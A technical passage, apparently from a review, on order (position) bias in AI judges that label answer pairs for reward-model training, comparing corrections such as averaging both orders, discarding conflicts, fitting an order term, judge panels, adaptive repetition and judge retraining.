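| One verdict, y1 always second | −0.19 | −1.14 | All |
| Average the two probabilities | 0.37 | 0.23 | All |
| Record a conflict as a tie | 0.37 | 0.23 | All |
| Average the two log-odds | 0.40 | 0.40 | All |
| Keep only pairs with agreeing verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 48% and 31% |
| Fit b alongside the scores | 0.40 | 0.40 | All |

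### Averages and ties

Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities from the two orders and trained their reward model on the resulting soft label. In the example this gives 59.1% instead of 59.9%, and Cai and colleagues derive the exact loss. Let u be the margin by which the judge would prefer the better answer if order had no effect, and t its net lean on equal answers, both as fractions. Averaging multiplies the margin by

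(1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

On close pairs, u is near zero, so the fraction of the margin lost is about t². A lean of 10 percentage points reduces the margin by 1%, and a lean of 28.6 points reduces it by 8%.

Some judges return only a winner. The developer can then count a conflict as half a win for each answer. If y1 wins with probability p when it comes first and q when it comes second, the expected label is

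pq + ½[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = ½(p + q)

This is the same as averaging the probabilities, although each label is cruder. In the example, both verdicts favour y1 on 33% of pairs and y2 on 15%, and they conflict on the other 52%.

Averaging log-odds avoids the shrinkage. The order term raises y1's log-odds to 0.99 in one order and lowers them to −0.19 in the other, and the average is exactly 0.4. The rule needs the judge's probabilities, because a bare verdict amounts to a probability of 0 or 1, which has no finite log-odds. It is also sensitive to extreme probabilities. If a judge gives an answer 99% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, averaging log-odds gives a label of 83%. Changing the 99% to 99.99% would raise the label to 98%, while the plain average would stay near 60%. Few judges' probabilities are accurate enough to justify that increase, so the plain average is probably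 safer for a judge with a mild lean.

The two kinds of average always pick the same winner, but a developer who keeps only that winner loses the size of the preference. Every pair like the example then counts as a certain win for y1.

Averaging a judge's verdicts from both orders does little for its accuracy on standard tests. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares one order with the average of both for 18 judges on 1,850 pairs, and calls averaging "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". One judge, Qwen3.6, appeared to get worse, but only because it gave no valid answer in the second order on 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the first. In *LCES* (2025), which grades student essays through AI comparisons, correcting for position mainly helped the judges that flipped often. On one set of essays, Mistral-7B flipped on 51.4% of pairs, and the correction raised its agreement with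 human grades from 0.510 to 0.536, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement went from 0.648 to 0.645.

The model predicts small gains like these when the better answer is equally likely to come first or second. We can infer little from them about cases where order is confounded with quality, where a single verdict per pair would do more harm.

### Discarding conflicts

Many developers keep a pair only if the same answer wins in both orders. Under the order-term model, if the two verdicts are independent, the odds that a surviving pair favours y1 are

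pq / [(1 − p)(1 − q)] = exp(Δ + b) · exp(Δ − b) = exp(2Δ)

The order term drops out, but the preference gap doubles. In the example, y1 wins 69% of the surviving pairs instead of 60%. Doubling every gap has the same effect on policy training as halving β. In the earlier example of summaries that improve an answer by 0.20, training would raise their share from 10% to 86% instead of 45%. A developer can recover the correct gaps, whether they are large or small, by dividing the scores by two, which isn't possible after averaging probabilities. If one answer gains more than the other from being shown first, that difference remains after filtering and also doubles.

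The filter discards close pairs much more often than clear ones. For equally good answers, the share kept is 2s(1 − s), where s is how often the judge picks the answer shown first. A judge with s = 64.3% keeps 46% of these pairs, and one with s = 82.3% keeps 29%. With a quality gap of 2, the first judge keeps 76% of pairs, and with a gap of 4 it keeps 96%. The filtered dataset therefore overstates how often one answer is clearly better.

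Stricter filters exaggerate the preference more. If a developer keeps only pairs on which eight independent verdicts agree, four in each order, the odds become exp(8Δ), and y1 wins 96% of the surviving pairs in the example. Few close pairs would survive. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) pools repeated verdicts from two judges on 120 items, each with 12 wordings of the prompt. In 61.8% of cases at least one verdict went each way, though only 5.4% were evenly split.

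The formula changes for a judge that always answers the same way, as models nearly do at temperature 0. Its verdicts conflict whenever the quality gap is smaller than the order term and agree whenever it is larger. Discarding conflicts therefore removes every close pair and leaves only pairs that one answer is certain to win. The reward model's learned preference then depends on how the gaps vary from pair to pair. Suppose one kind of answer is better by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. With no order term, this judge would prefer that kind on 66% of pairs. With b at 0.59, the filter keeps 59% of the pairs, and the better kind wins 73% of them, which makes the preference about 1.5 times as large in log-odds. Counting conflicts as ties would instead shrink the preference slightly, to an average label of 63%.

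A developer can also discard part of a comparison instead of the whole pair. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to compare two pieces of code on several criteria, such as robustness or how closely a web page matches the request. The system repeats each comparison in the opposite order and drops the criteria on which the verdict changes. A final judge then chooses between the two using the remaining criteria. This step raised agreement with human preferences from 63.6% to 64.6% on 3,785 pairs, though a one-point gain on a sample of this size could be partly due to chance. The whole system, which includes guidance distilled from human choices, reached 66.3%, compared with 60.4% for a single direct verdict. The final judge sees the two answers in only one order, so its own order bias can still affect the label.

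### Estimating the judge's lean

If a developer knows b and the judge gives probabilities, one verdict per pair is enough. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) describes a simple correction that multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by a constant, chosen so that both positions win equally often overall. This is the same as adding a constant to the log-odds. For the 64.3% judge, the constant is about 0.555, which raises y1's chance in second place from 45% to the correct 60%.

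A developer can also learn b while training the reward model, by predicting each verdict with

P(first answer wins) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + b)

After training, b can be dropped, leaving only the scores. This works only if the dataset records the order and the order varies in the right way.

Cai and colleagues state exactly what variation is needed. In their condition, each answer is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. Each step around a closed loop adds 1 to the loop's total if the answer you are leaving came first in that comparison, and subtracts 1 if it came second. If all the answers are connected, b can be told apart from quality whenever at least one loop has a nonzero total. A pair judged in both orders is the shortest such loop, with a total of 2.

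Any loop of three answers also makes it possible to estimate b, because each comparison adds or subtracts b once, and three such terms can't cancel out. Suppose a script always shows answers in alphabetical order, and quality alone favors A over B by 1 in log-odds and B over C by 1. If b is 0.59, the log-odds for the first answer are 1.59 for A against B, 1.59 for B against C, and 2.59 for A against C. If only quality mattered, the first two would add up to the third. They exceed it by 0.59, which is b. The labels can therefore contain enough information to correct for order even when each pair is shown in only one order.

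If developers compare only new models with old baselines and always show the new model first, the order effects around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. This happens because every loop alternates between new models and baselines, however many models the developer adds.

As with circular preferences, the three-answer estimate is wrong if the judge's preference for A over C doesn't equal the sum of its preferences for A over B and B over C. If the judge really prefers A to C by only 1.5, the same arithmetic gives an order term of 1.09 instead of 0.59. Judging each pair in both orders avoids this problem.

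DIAL, a method from Cai and colleagues, fits an order term for each judge and then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the scores. In simulations with four judges, 20,000 AI verdicts and one item of each pair shown first 75% of the time, its estimates of b were typically off by 0.04. When the researchers let each judge's order term vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, which breaks the model's assumption, the typical error in the average order term rose to 0.11. Agreement between the fitted ranking and the true human ranking fell from about 0.98 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, but remained above the 0.89 from the human comparisons alone.

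Their test on real verdicts, described above, still included 5% of the swapped copies. On Chatbot Arena, a set of comparisons among 20 chatbots, they gradually removed all the swapped copies, and the fits with an order term remained stable. This is expected under the loop condition, because the data covered 189 of the 190 possible pairs of models and so contained many three-model loops.

A typical preference dataset has no such loops among individual answers, because each answer appears in only one comparison. Developers have to rely instead on the same features, or the models that wrote the answers, appearing in both positions, which random order provides.

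### Why the same method fails for length

A developer can't fit and discard every bias this way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can't separate a preference for long answers from a preference for good ones.

Suppose a long answer beats a short one by 1 in log-odds. The long one may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. Swapping their order changes the sign of the order term but not the length bonus, which stays with the long answer. Comparing more answers doesn't separate these explanations either, because adding any amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from the length bonus leaves every predicted verdict the same.

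Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. They changed the assumed length bonus by up to 1 in either direction and measured how much the best possible fit worsened. It worsened by 0.0000 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) in every set, including those with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. They then treated the short and long versions of each text as equal in quality, reasoning that the extra clauses added no content. With this assumption, the fit worsened by 10.8 nats with 8 texts and 172.7 nats with 40.

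Swapping the order and taking a majority vote did not help the judges find the five best answers in a set. They found 61% with or without the vote, and about 85% after a correction for length. The comparison is slightly biased against swapping, because the uncorrected scores already used both orders. The length correction assumes that length is unrelated to quality. On a set of news summaries where people preferred longer ones, it reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

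When presentation order is confounded, an answer's position can be as fixed as its length. However, swapping two answers is much easier than rewriting one at a different length without changing its quality.

However, a judge's b can change between tasks and prompts. Across the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested, the order terms ranged from −2.40 to +1.74. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the closest to zero, at +0.05, but its order term on news summaries in *BayesJudge* was −4.7. A developer should therefore estimate b again for each new task and prompt.

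### Repeated verdicts and panels of judges

Asking the same question again in the same order doesn't remove the lean. When y1 comes second, the judge in the example picks the worse answer 55% of the time. With a majority vote over more verdicts, the wrong answer wins more often:

| Verdicts, all with y1 second | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 25 | 68% |
| 101 | 83% |

With 50 verdicts in each order, the better answer wins about 97% of the time. Repetition averages out randomness but not any bias the verdicts share, so it helps only after the order is balanced. It can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In simulations, Cai and colleagues found that their error ranges became too narrow as verdicts accumulated if they treated repeated verdicts on the same pair as independent evidence.

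A panel of different judges has the same weakness to the extent that its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

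With φ at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Developers can't always identify the best judge, however, because they need reliable answers from another source to do so. Kohli found a similar overlap, with 2.0 effective votes, when the nine judges compared pairs of chatbot answers.

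That study measured shared errors of every kind and didn't isolate order effects. The arithmetic for order is simpler. If every judge sees y1 first, averaging their log-odds gives the average quality gap plus the average order term. The 15 order terms that Xu and colleagues report average about +0.24, so a panel of all 15 would cancel much of the lean. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 all had order terms between 0.95 and 1.42, and a panel of those four would cancel almost nothing. (Some of these estimates come from very few sets of answers.)

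A developer who already uses several judges can show y1 first to half of them and second to the rest. This requires no extra calls, and the order effect cancels out if both halves favor the same position equally strongly.

### Two verdicts per pair or twice as many pairs

With a fixed budget, a developer can balance order by judging each pair twice, once in each order, or by judging twice as many pairs once, each in a random order. The expected label is the same either way, so the better choice is the one with less random error.

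Suppose the developer wants to learn whether a feature makes answers better, and answers with the feature win about half the time. A single label is a win (1) or a loss (0) and has a variance of ¼, so averaging the labels from two calls on two different pairs gives a variance of ⅛. If the two calls instead judge the same pair in both orders, the average is ½ when the verdict flips and 0 or 1 when it doesn't. Its variance is (1 − f)/4, where f is the flip rate. Judging the same pair twice therefore gives a lower variance only if the verdict flips on more than half of all pairs.

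The third option is to judge each pair once in random order, record the order, and fit b. This removes the variation that the average lean causes. It multiplies the number of calls needed by about 4m(1 − m), where m is how often the judge picks the first-shown response across the dataset. The table applies both formulas to judges from earlier tests. A value of 1 means the method needs as many calls as judging each pair once in random order without recording the order.

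| Judge and task | Flip rate | Calls needed, each pair judged twice | Calls needed, judged once with b fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 18% | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Typical judge, near-identical stories | 41% | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DevBench | 46% | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, DevBench | 77% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | about 82% | 0.36 | 0.98 |

For most of these judges, fitting b is at least as good as judging twice, and under the order-term model this should always be true when b is constant. In the last row b isn't constant, because Llama 3 8B's lean changed direction with the quality of the résumés. (Its flip rate here assumes independent verdicts within each level of quality.) The opposite leans nearly cancel when averaged into a single b, so fitting it corrects almost nothing, while a swap deals with each pair separately.

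New pairs also cost money to produce, which lowers the flip rate at which judging twice becomes worthwhile. The threshold falls from 50% to 33% if writing two new answers costs as much as one call to the judge, and to 25% if it costs as much as two. A developer with a fixed set of answers can't buy new pairs, so it should spend any spare budget on judging its existing pairs in the opposite order.

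Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested this choice for ranking texts. They estimated the judge's lean from its average probability for the first position, reasoning that two randomly ordered texts should be equally good on average. With the same number of calls, the one-order and two-order methods performed about equally well, and one order was often better when comparisons were scarce. That agrees with the calculation for judges with moderate flip rates. However, they were ranking a fixed set of texts, not training a reward model.

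### Repeating only the unsettled pairs

Developers can vary the number of calls they make for each pair. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) judge each pair once in both orders and stop if one answer is ahead. If the votes are tied, they judge the pair in both orders again, up to 12 times. They tested this with three unnamed models on a set of search results and four preference datasets designed for DPO.

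This works because most judges are unstable in only one of the two orders. When the first-place lean and the quality gap both favour y1, the judge picks y1 every time. In the opposite order the two conflict, and the verdict varies. Vardasbi and colleagues found that for 94% to 99% of pairs, at least one order gave the same verdict in all 12 repeats. One stray verdict in the unstable order is then enough to show which answer the judge prefers.

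At the temperature of 0.1 they used, log-odds are ten times as large as at temperature 1. The judge in the example would almost always pick y1 when it comes first and pick it 13% of the time when it comes second. Each round therefore has about a 13% chance of settling the pair in y1's favour, and about one in five such pairs would still be tied after 12 rounds.

| Method | Average calls per pair, preference datasets | Average calls per pair, search results |
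|---|---|---|
| Each order once | 2 | 2 |
| Repeat until one answer leads | 3.3 to 9.4 | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| Same, but stop early on likely ties | 2.6 to 4.7 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| Each order 12 times | 24 | 24 |

Repeating the comparison until one answer led was as accurate as always using 24 calls, and it used 81% fewer calls on average. The third method uses the judge's stated confidence to predict which pairs will stay tied and stops judging them sooner. It used 87% fewer calls and was slightly less accurate. Both methods were clearly more accurate than judging once in each order.

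Handling each pair separately mattered in these data because the direction of the lean changed from pair to pair. On one preference dataset, a model favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came second on 33%, and was fully consistent on the remaining 37%. Its average lean was close to zero, so a fitted b would have missed nearly all of the order effect.

The savings look large partly because the baseline of 24 calls per pair is high. On the preference datasets, the method still used 1.7 to 4.7 times as many calls as collecting one verdict in each order. It also records a clear winner for pairs that the judge found almost even, which exaggerates small preferences in training. Vardasbi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the verdicts but did not train a model on them. For a reward model, the extra calls would often be more useful for labeling new pairs. The method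 is better suited to small collections where each verdict matters, such as the test pairs developers use to choose a judge.

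## Making the judge itself less sensitive to order

Developers can also try to reduce the judge's lean toward one position by changing its instructions, its internal computation or its training, or by never showing it two answers at once. Balancing the order and combining verdicts leave the judge unchanged. Several of the methods in this section make the judge give the same verdict in both orders more often, but that verdict can still be wrong.

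### Telling the judge to ignore order

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to avoid position bias, but this can make the bias worse. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey, an engineer at the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, describes tests in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. When the labels were (A) and (B), adding such an instruction increased the judge's lean towards the second option by more than five percentage points. In another, more balanced setup, the judge chose option A only 26.6% of the time after a similar instruction. Arbitrary labels such as "ID_123" worked better, reducing the lean by four to seven points. The essay gives no margins of error, so these figures are rough.

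A larger test had similar results. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a longer instruction on three benchmarks and measured how well their verdicts agreed after swapping the answers or their labels. The instruction lowered agreement in 12 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, Qwen-14B's average fell from 28.7 to 15.9, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. The instruction also told judges to disregard length and option letters, so the sentence about order may not be the only cause.

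Instructions can suppress other biases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied judges that favour answers with citations. In one set of close pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly vaguer answer 50.5% of the time when that answer had citations. Strict instructions to ignore citations cut this to zero. But they also made judges declare ties between answers of clearly different quality. In that set, two human annotators had both preferred the same answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Perhaps citations are easier to ignore than order because the judge can see them in the text, whereas nothing in a single prompt shows how it would have judged the answers in the other order.

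### Changing the computation or the output

In a standard language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can take the first answer into account while processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes how far apart tokens are. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces position bias to these two features and changes both with a method called PINE.

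PINE lets the model use each answer when processing the other, and treats the answer being processed as the last one. It uses the model's attention scores, calculated without position information, to measure how relevant each answer is to the text being processed, and places the more relevant answer closer to that text. None of these steps uses the original order of the answers, so the output is provably the same whichever answer comes first. The words within each answer keep their normal order.

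On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, PINE raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6% on reasoning questions, but only from 76.0% to 77.4% overall. Qwen 1.5 72B's overall accuracy fell by about a point. PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary verdict, so the fairest comparison is with asking the judge in both orders and averaging the verdicts. For Llama 3 8B, PINE scored 73.4% on reasoning against 69.0% for averaging, and 66.7% against 65.9% overall.

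Developers can use PINE only if they can change the model's internal computation, which rules out most closed models. The proof covers only the order of the two blocks of text. If one block includes the label "A" and the judge is biased toward that letter, developers still have to balance the labels. Wang and colleagues also found in a pilot test that adding up the attention scores over each answer's tokens, instead of averaging them, turned the position bias into a length bias.

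CalibraEval leaves the model alone and corrects its output probabilities. For a sample of pairs, it records the judge's probability for "A" in three arrangements:

- s0, when answer y1 is labelled A and comes first
- s1, when y1 keeps the label A but comes second
- s2, when the two answers trade places but the labels don't, so that A now refers to y2

For an unbiased judge, s0 would equal s1, and s0 and s2 would add up to 1. CalibraEval looks for an increasing function g that brings the corrected probabilities close to this, by minimising the sum over all pairs of

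[g(s0) + g(s2) − 1]² + [g(s0) − g(s1)]² − λ[g(s0) − g(s2)]²

The last term stops g from turning every probability into 0.5, which would be consistent but wouldn't show which answer is better. The method needs no human preferences. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 64.3% of the time, a good g would turn 64.3% into 50%. If the order term is constant, g subtracts b from the log-odds, but g can also follow other curves.

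On RewardBench, ChatGPT recognised correct answers more evenly under the two options, with a measure of the unevenness falling from 16.8 to 5.5. Its accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 67.1%. GPT-4o was already fairly consistent and barely improved.

Because g depends only on the judge's probability, it can't correct an order bias that varies from pair to pair. If a judge gives "A" 80% on one pair because A is better and 80% on another because A comes first, g corrects both by the same amount. A judge like Llama 3 8B, which favoured the first of two strong résumés and the second of two weak ones, would keep much of its bias.

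### Training the judge on both orders

Developers can also train a judge on pairs where they already know the better answer. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 such pairs in *J1*. For maths problems, the worse answer was wrong. For other prompts, a model wrote the worse answer in response to a distorted version of the question. The judge wrote its reasoning before each verdict and received a reward for choosing the better answer.

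The researchers compared three versions of this training for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One showed each pair in a single random order and another showed it in both orders. The third also used both orders, but paid the reward only if the judge was right in both. They then tested the judges on questions with checkable answers:

| Training | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
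|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% and 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 58.3% and 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% and 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, right in both | 58.4% and 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Adding swapped copies of the pairs did not change the flip rate here. The stricter reward lowered it by about eight points, but accuracy in each order fell slightly, so some of the pairs that stopped flipping must have become wrong in both orders. Subtracting the last two columns from 100% suggests that the share of pairs wrong in both orders grew from about 24% to 27%.

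The stricter reward may encourage the judge to settle close calls by some feature of the text, such as length. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two answers is better. If it always picks the first, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it never earns the reward. If it picks at random each time, it earns the reward a quarter of the time. If it always picks the longer answer, it earns the reward half the time, even if length has nothing to do with quality. This could be bad for preference labels, because balancing the order doesn't remove a preference for length.

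On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, the stricter reward only lowered the flip rate from 27.7% to 26.0%. The judge trained on both orders was 11.7 points more accurate in the original order than in the swapped one. With the stricter reward, it was 12.3 points less accurate in the original order. Since the pairs were the same, the position bias probably reversed without shrinking much. The creative-writing judge that Jia and colleagues trained on balanced examples also started out with a position bias.

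*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the judge on example judgments, then trains it with DPO to prefer unbiased verdicts over biased ones, using pairs that vary the order, length or format of the answers. A later stage rewards consistency between the judge's comparisons and its scores for single answers. This consistency reached 65.5%, compared with 60.6% for the starting model. Agreement with human preferences on the PandaLM test set was 76.8%, or 75.7% without the DPO stage. The paper gives no separate flip rate, so these results don't show how much the training reduced order effects.

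A judge can be very repeatable and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of those they ran several times, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It was also the most biased, choosing one position about 69% of the time. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), which studies models that sort items into ordered categories, found that accuracy and consistency respond to different choices of model, prompt and procedure. None of the corrections it tested eliminated position bias.

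### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that scores each answer in a separate prompt can't be affected by the order of the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. The 8B version scored the better answer higher on 53.8% of test pairs and gave tied scores on 9.4%, while the best comparing judge was right in both orders on 43.9%. But a tie gives no preference, much like a flip, and if each tie counts as half right, the scoring judge's accuracy is 58.5%, close to the comparing judge's average of 58.3%. Scoring separately replaced many flips with clear verdicts without making the verdicts noticeably more accurate.

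A judge that sees both answers can detect when one omits a step or handles the same point better. When it scores them separately, it can't compare them directly and has to rely on a general standard for what deserves a 7 or an 8. Whitehouse and colleagues found that separate scores were closer together than side-by-side scores, so small differences are easier to miss.

The two methods can also give different results. In an example from Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 judged two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers reducing waste. When it scored them separately, it gave the first a 6 and the second an 8. It took more points off the first for omitting "all around the globe", although the second omitted it too. When it saw them together, it called them a tie. A developer using the separate scores would have recorded a clear preference for the second.

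A judge scoring a single answer usually gets a rubric, and the order of the scores in that rubric can affect its choice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* had six judges choose among five scores, each with a description, and rotated the list so that every score appeared in every position equally often. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%.

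The order of the criteria also matters. When a judge scored several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, in one prompt, moving a quality to a different position changed its average score by up to 0.80 points out of five. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

A judge normally scores both answers using the same rubric in the same order, so a shift that raises every score equally doesn't change which answer wins. But the shift can create a false preference if it is larger for some answers. For example, if the top score is listed last and a judge picks the last option when unsure, it could give higher scores to answers that are hard to assess. The order of the score options alone can change which answer wins, so developers who score answers separately should vary the order of the rubric, using the same orders for both answers.

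### A better judge or balanced order

Developers have to test the judge to find out whether any of these methods worked, and the result depends on which pairs they use. Order matters little when one answer is clearly better, so a judge with a strong order bias could easily pass a test made of clear cases. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. But two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often on JudgeBench, so harder pairs don't always reveal more bias.

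Testing a judge on identical answers isn't enough either. Zhao and colleagues found that judges called identical answers a tie in both orders, but their verdicts depended on order once one of the answers displayed citations. A developer would also have to repeat the test for each new judge.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 64.3% of the time, and answers with some feature always come first. Halving the judge's order term would still leave a false reward of about 0.29 for that feature, which multiplies the feature's odds by about 19 at β = 0.1. Tossing a coin for the order of each pair would bring the expected false reward to zero with the original judge and without extra judge calls, as long as all answers gain equally from coming first. The developer wouldn't need to know the judge's bias to do this.

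Making the judge less sensitive to order is more useful once the order is balanced. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 82.3% of the time, halving the order term would raise the share of a small quality gap that is preserved in the labels from 58% to about 87%. When some answers gain more than others from being shown first, balancing the order still leaves some false reward, and halving every gain would halve that reward.
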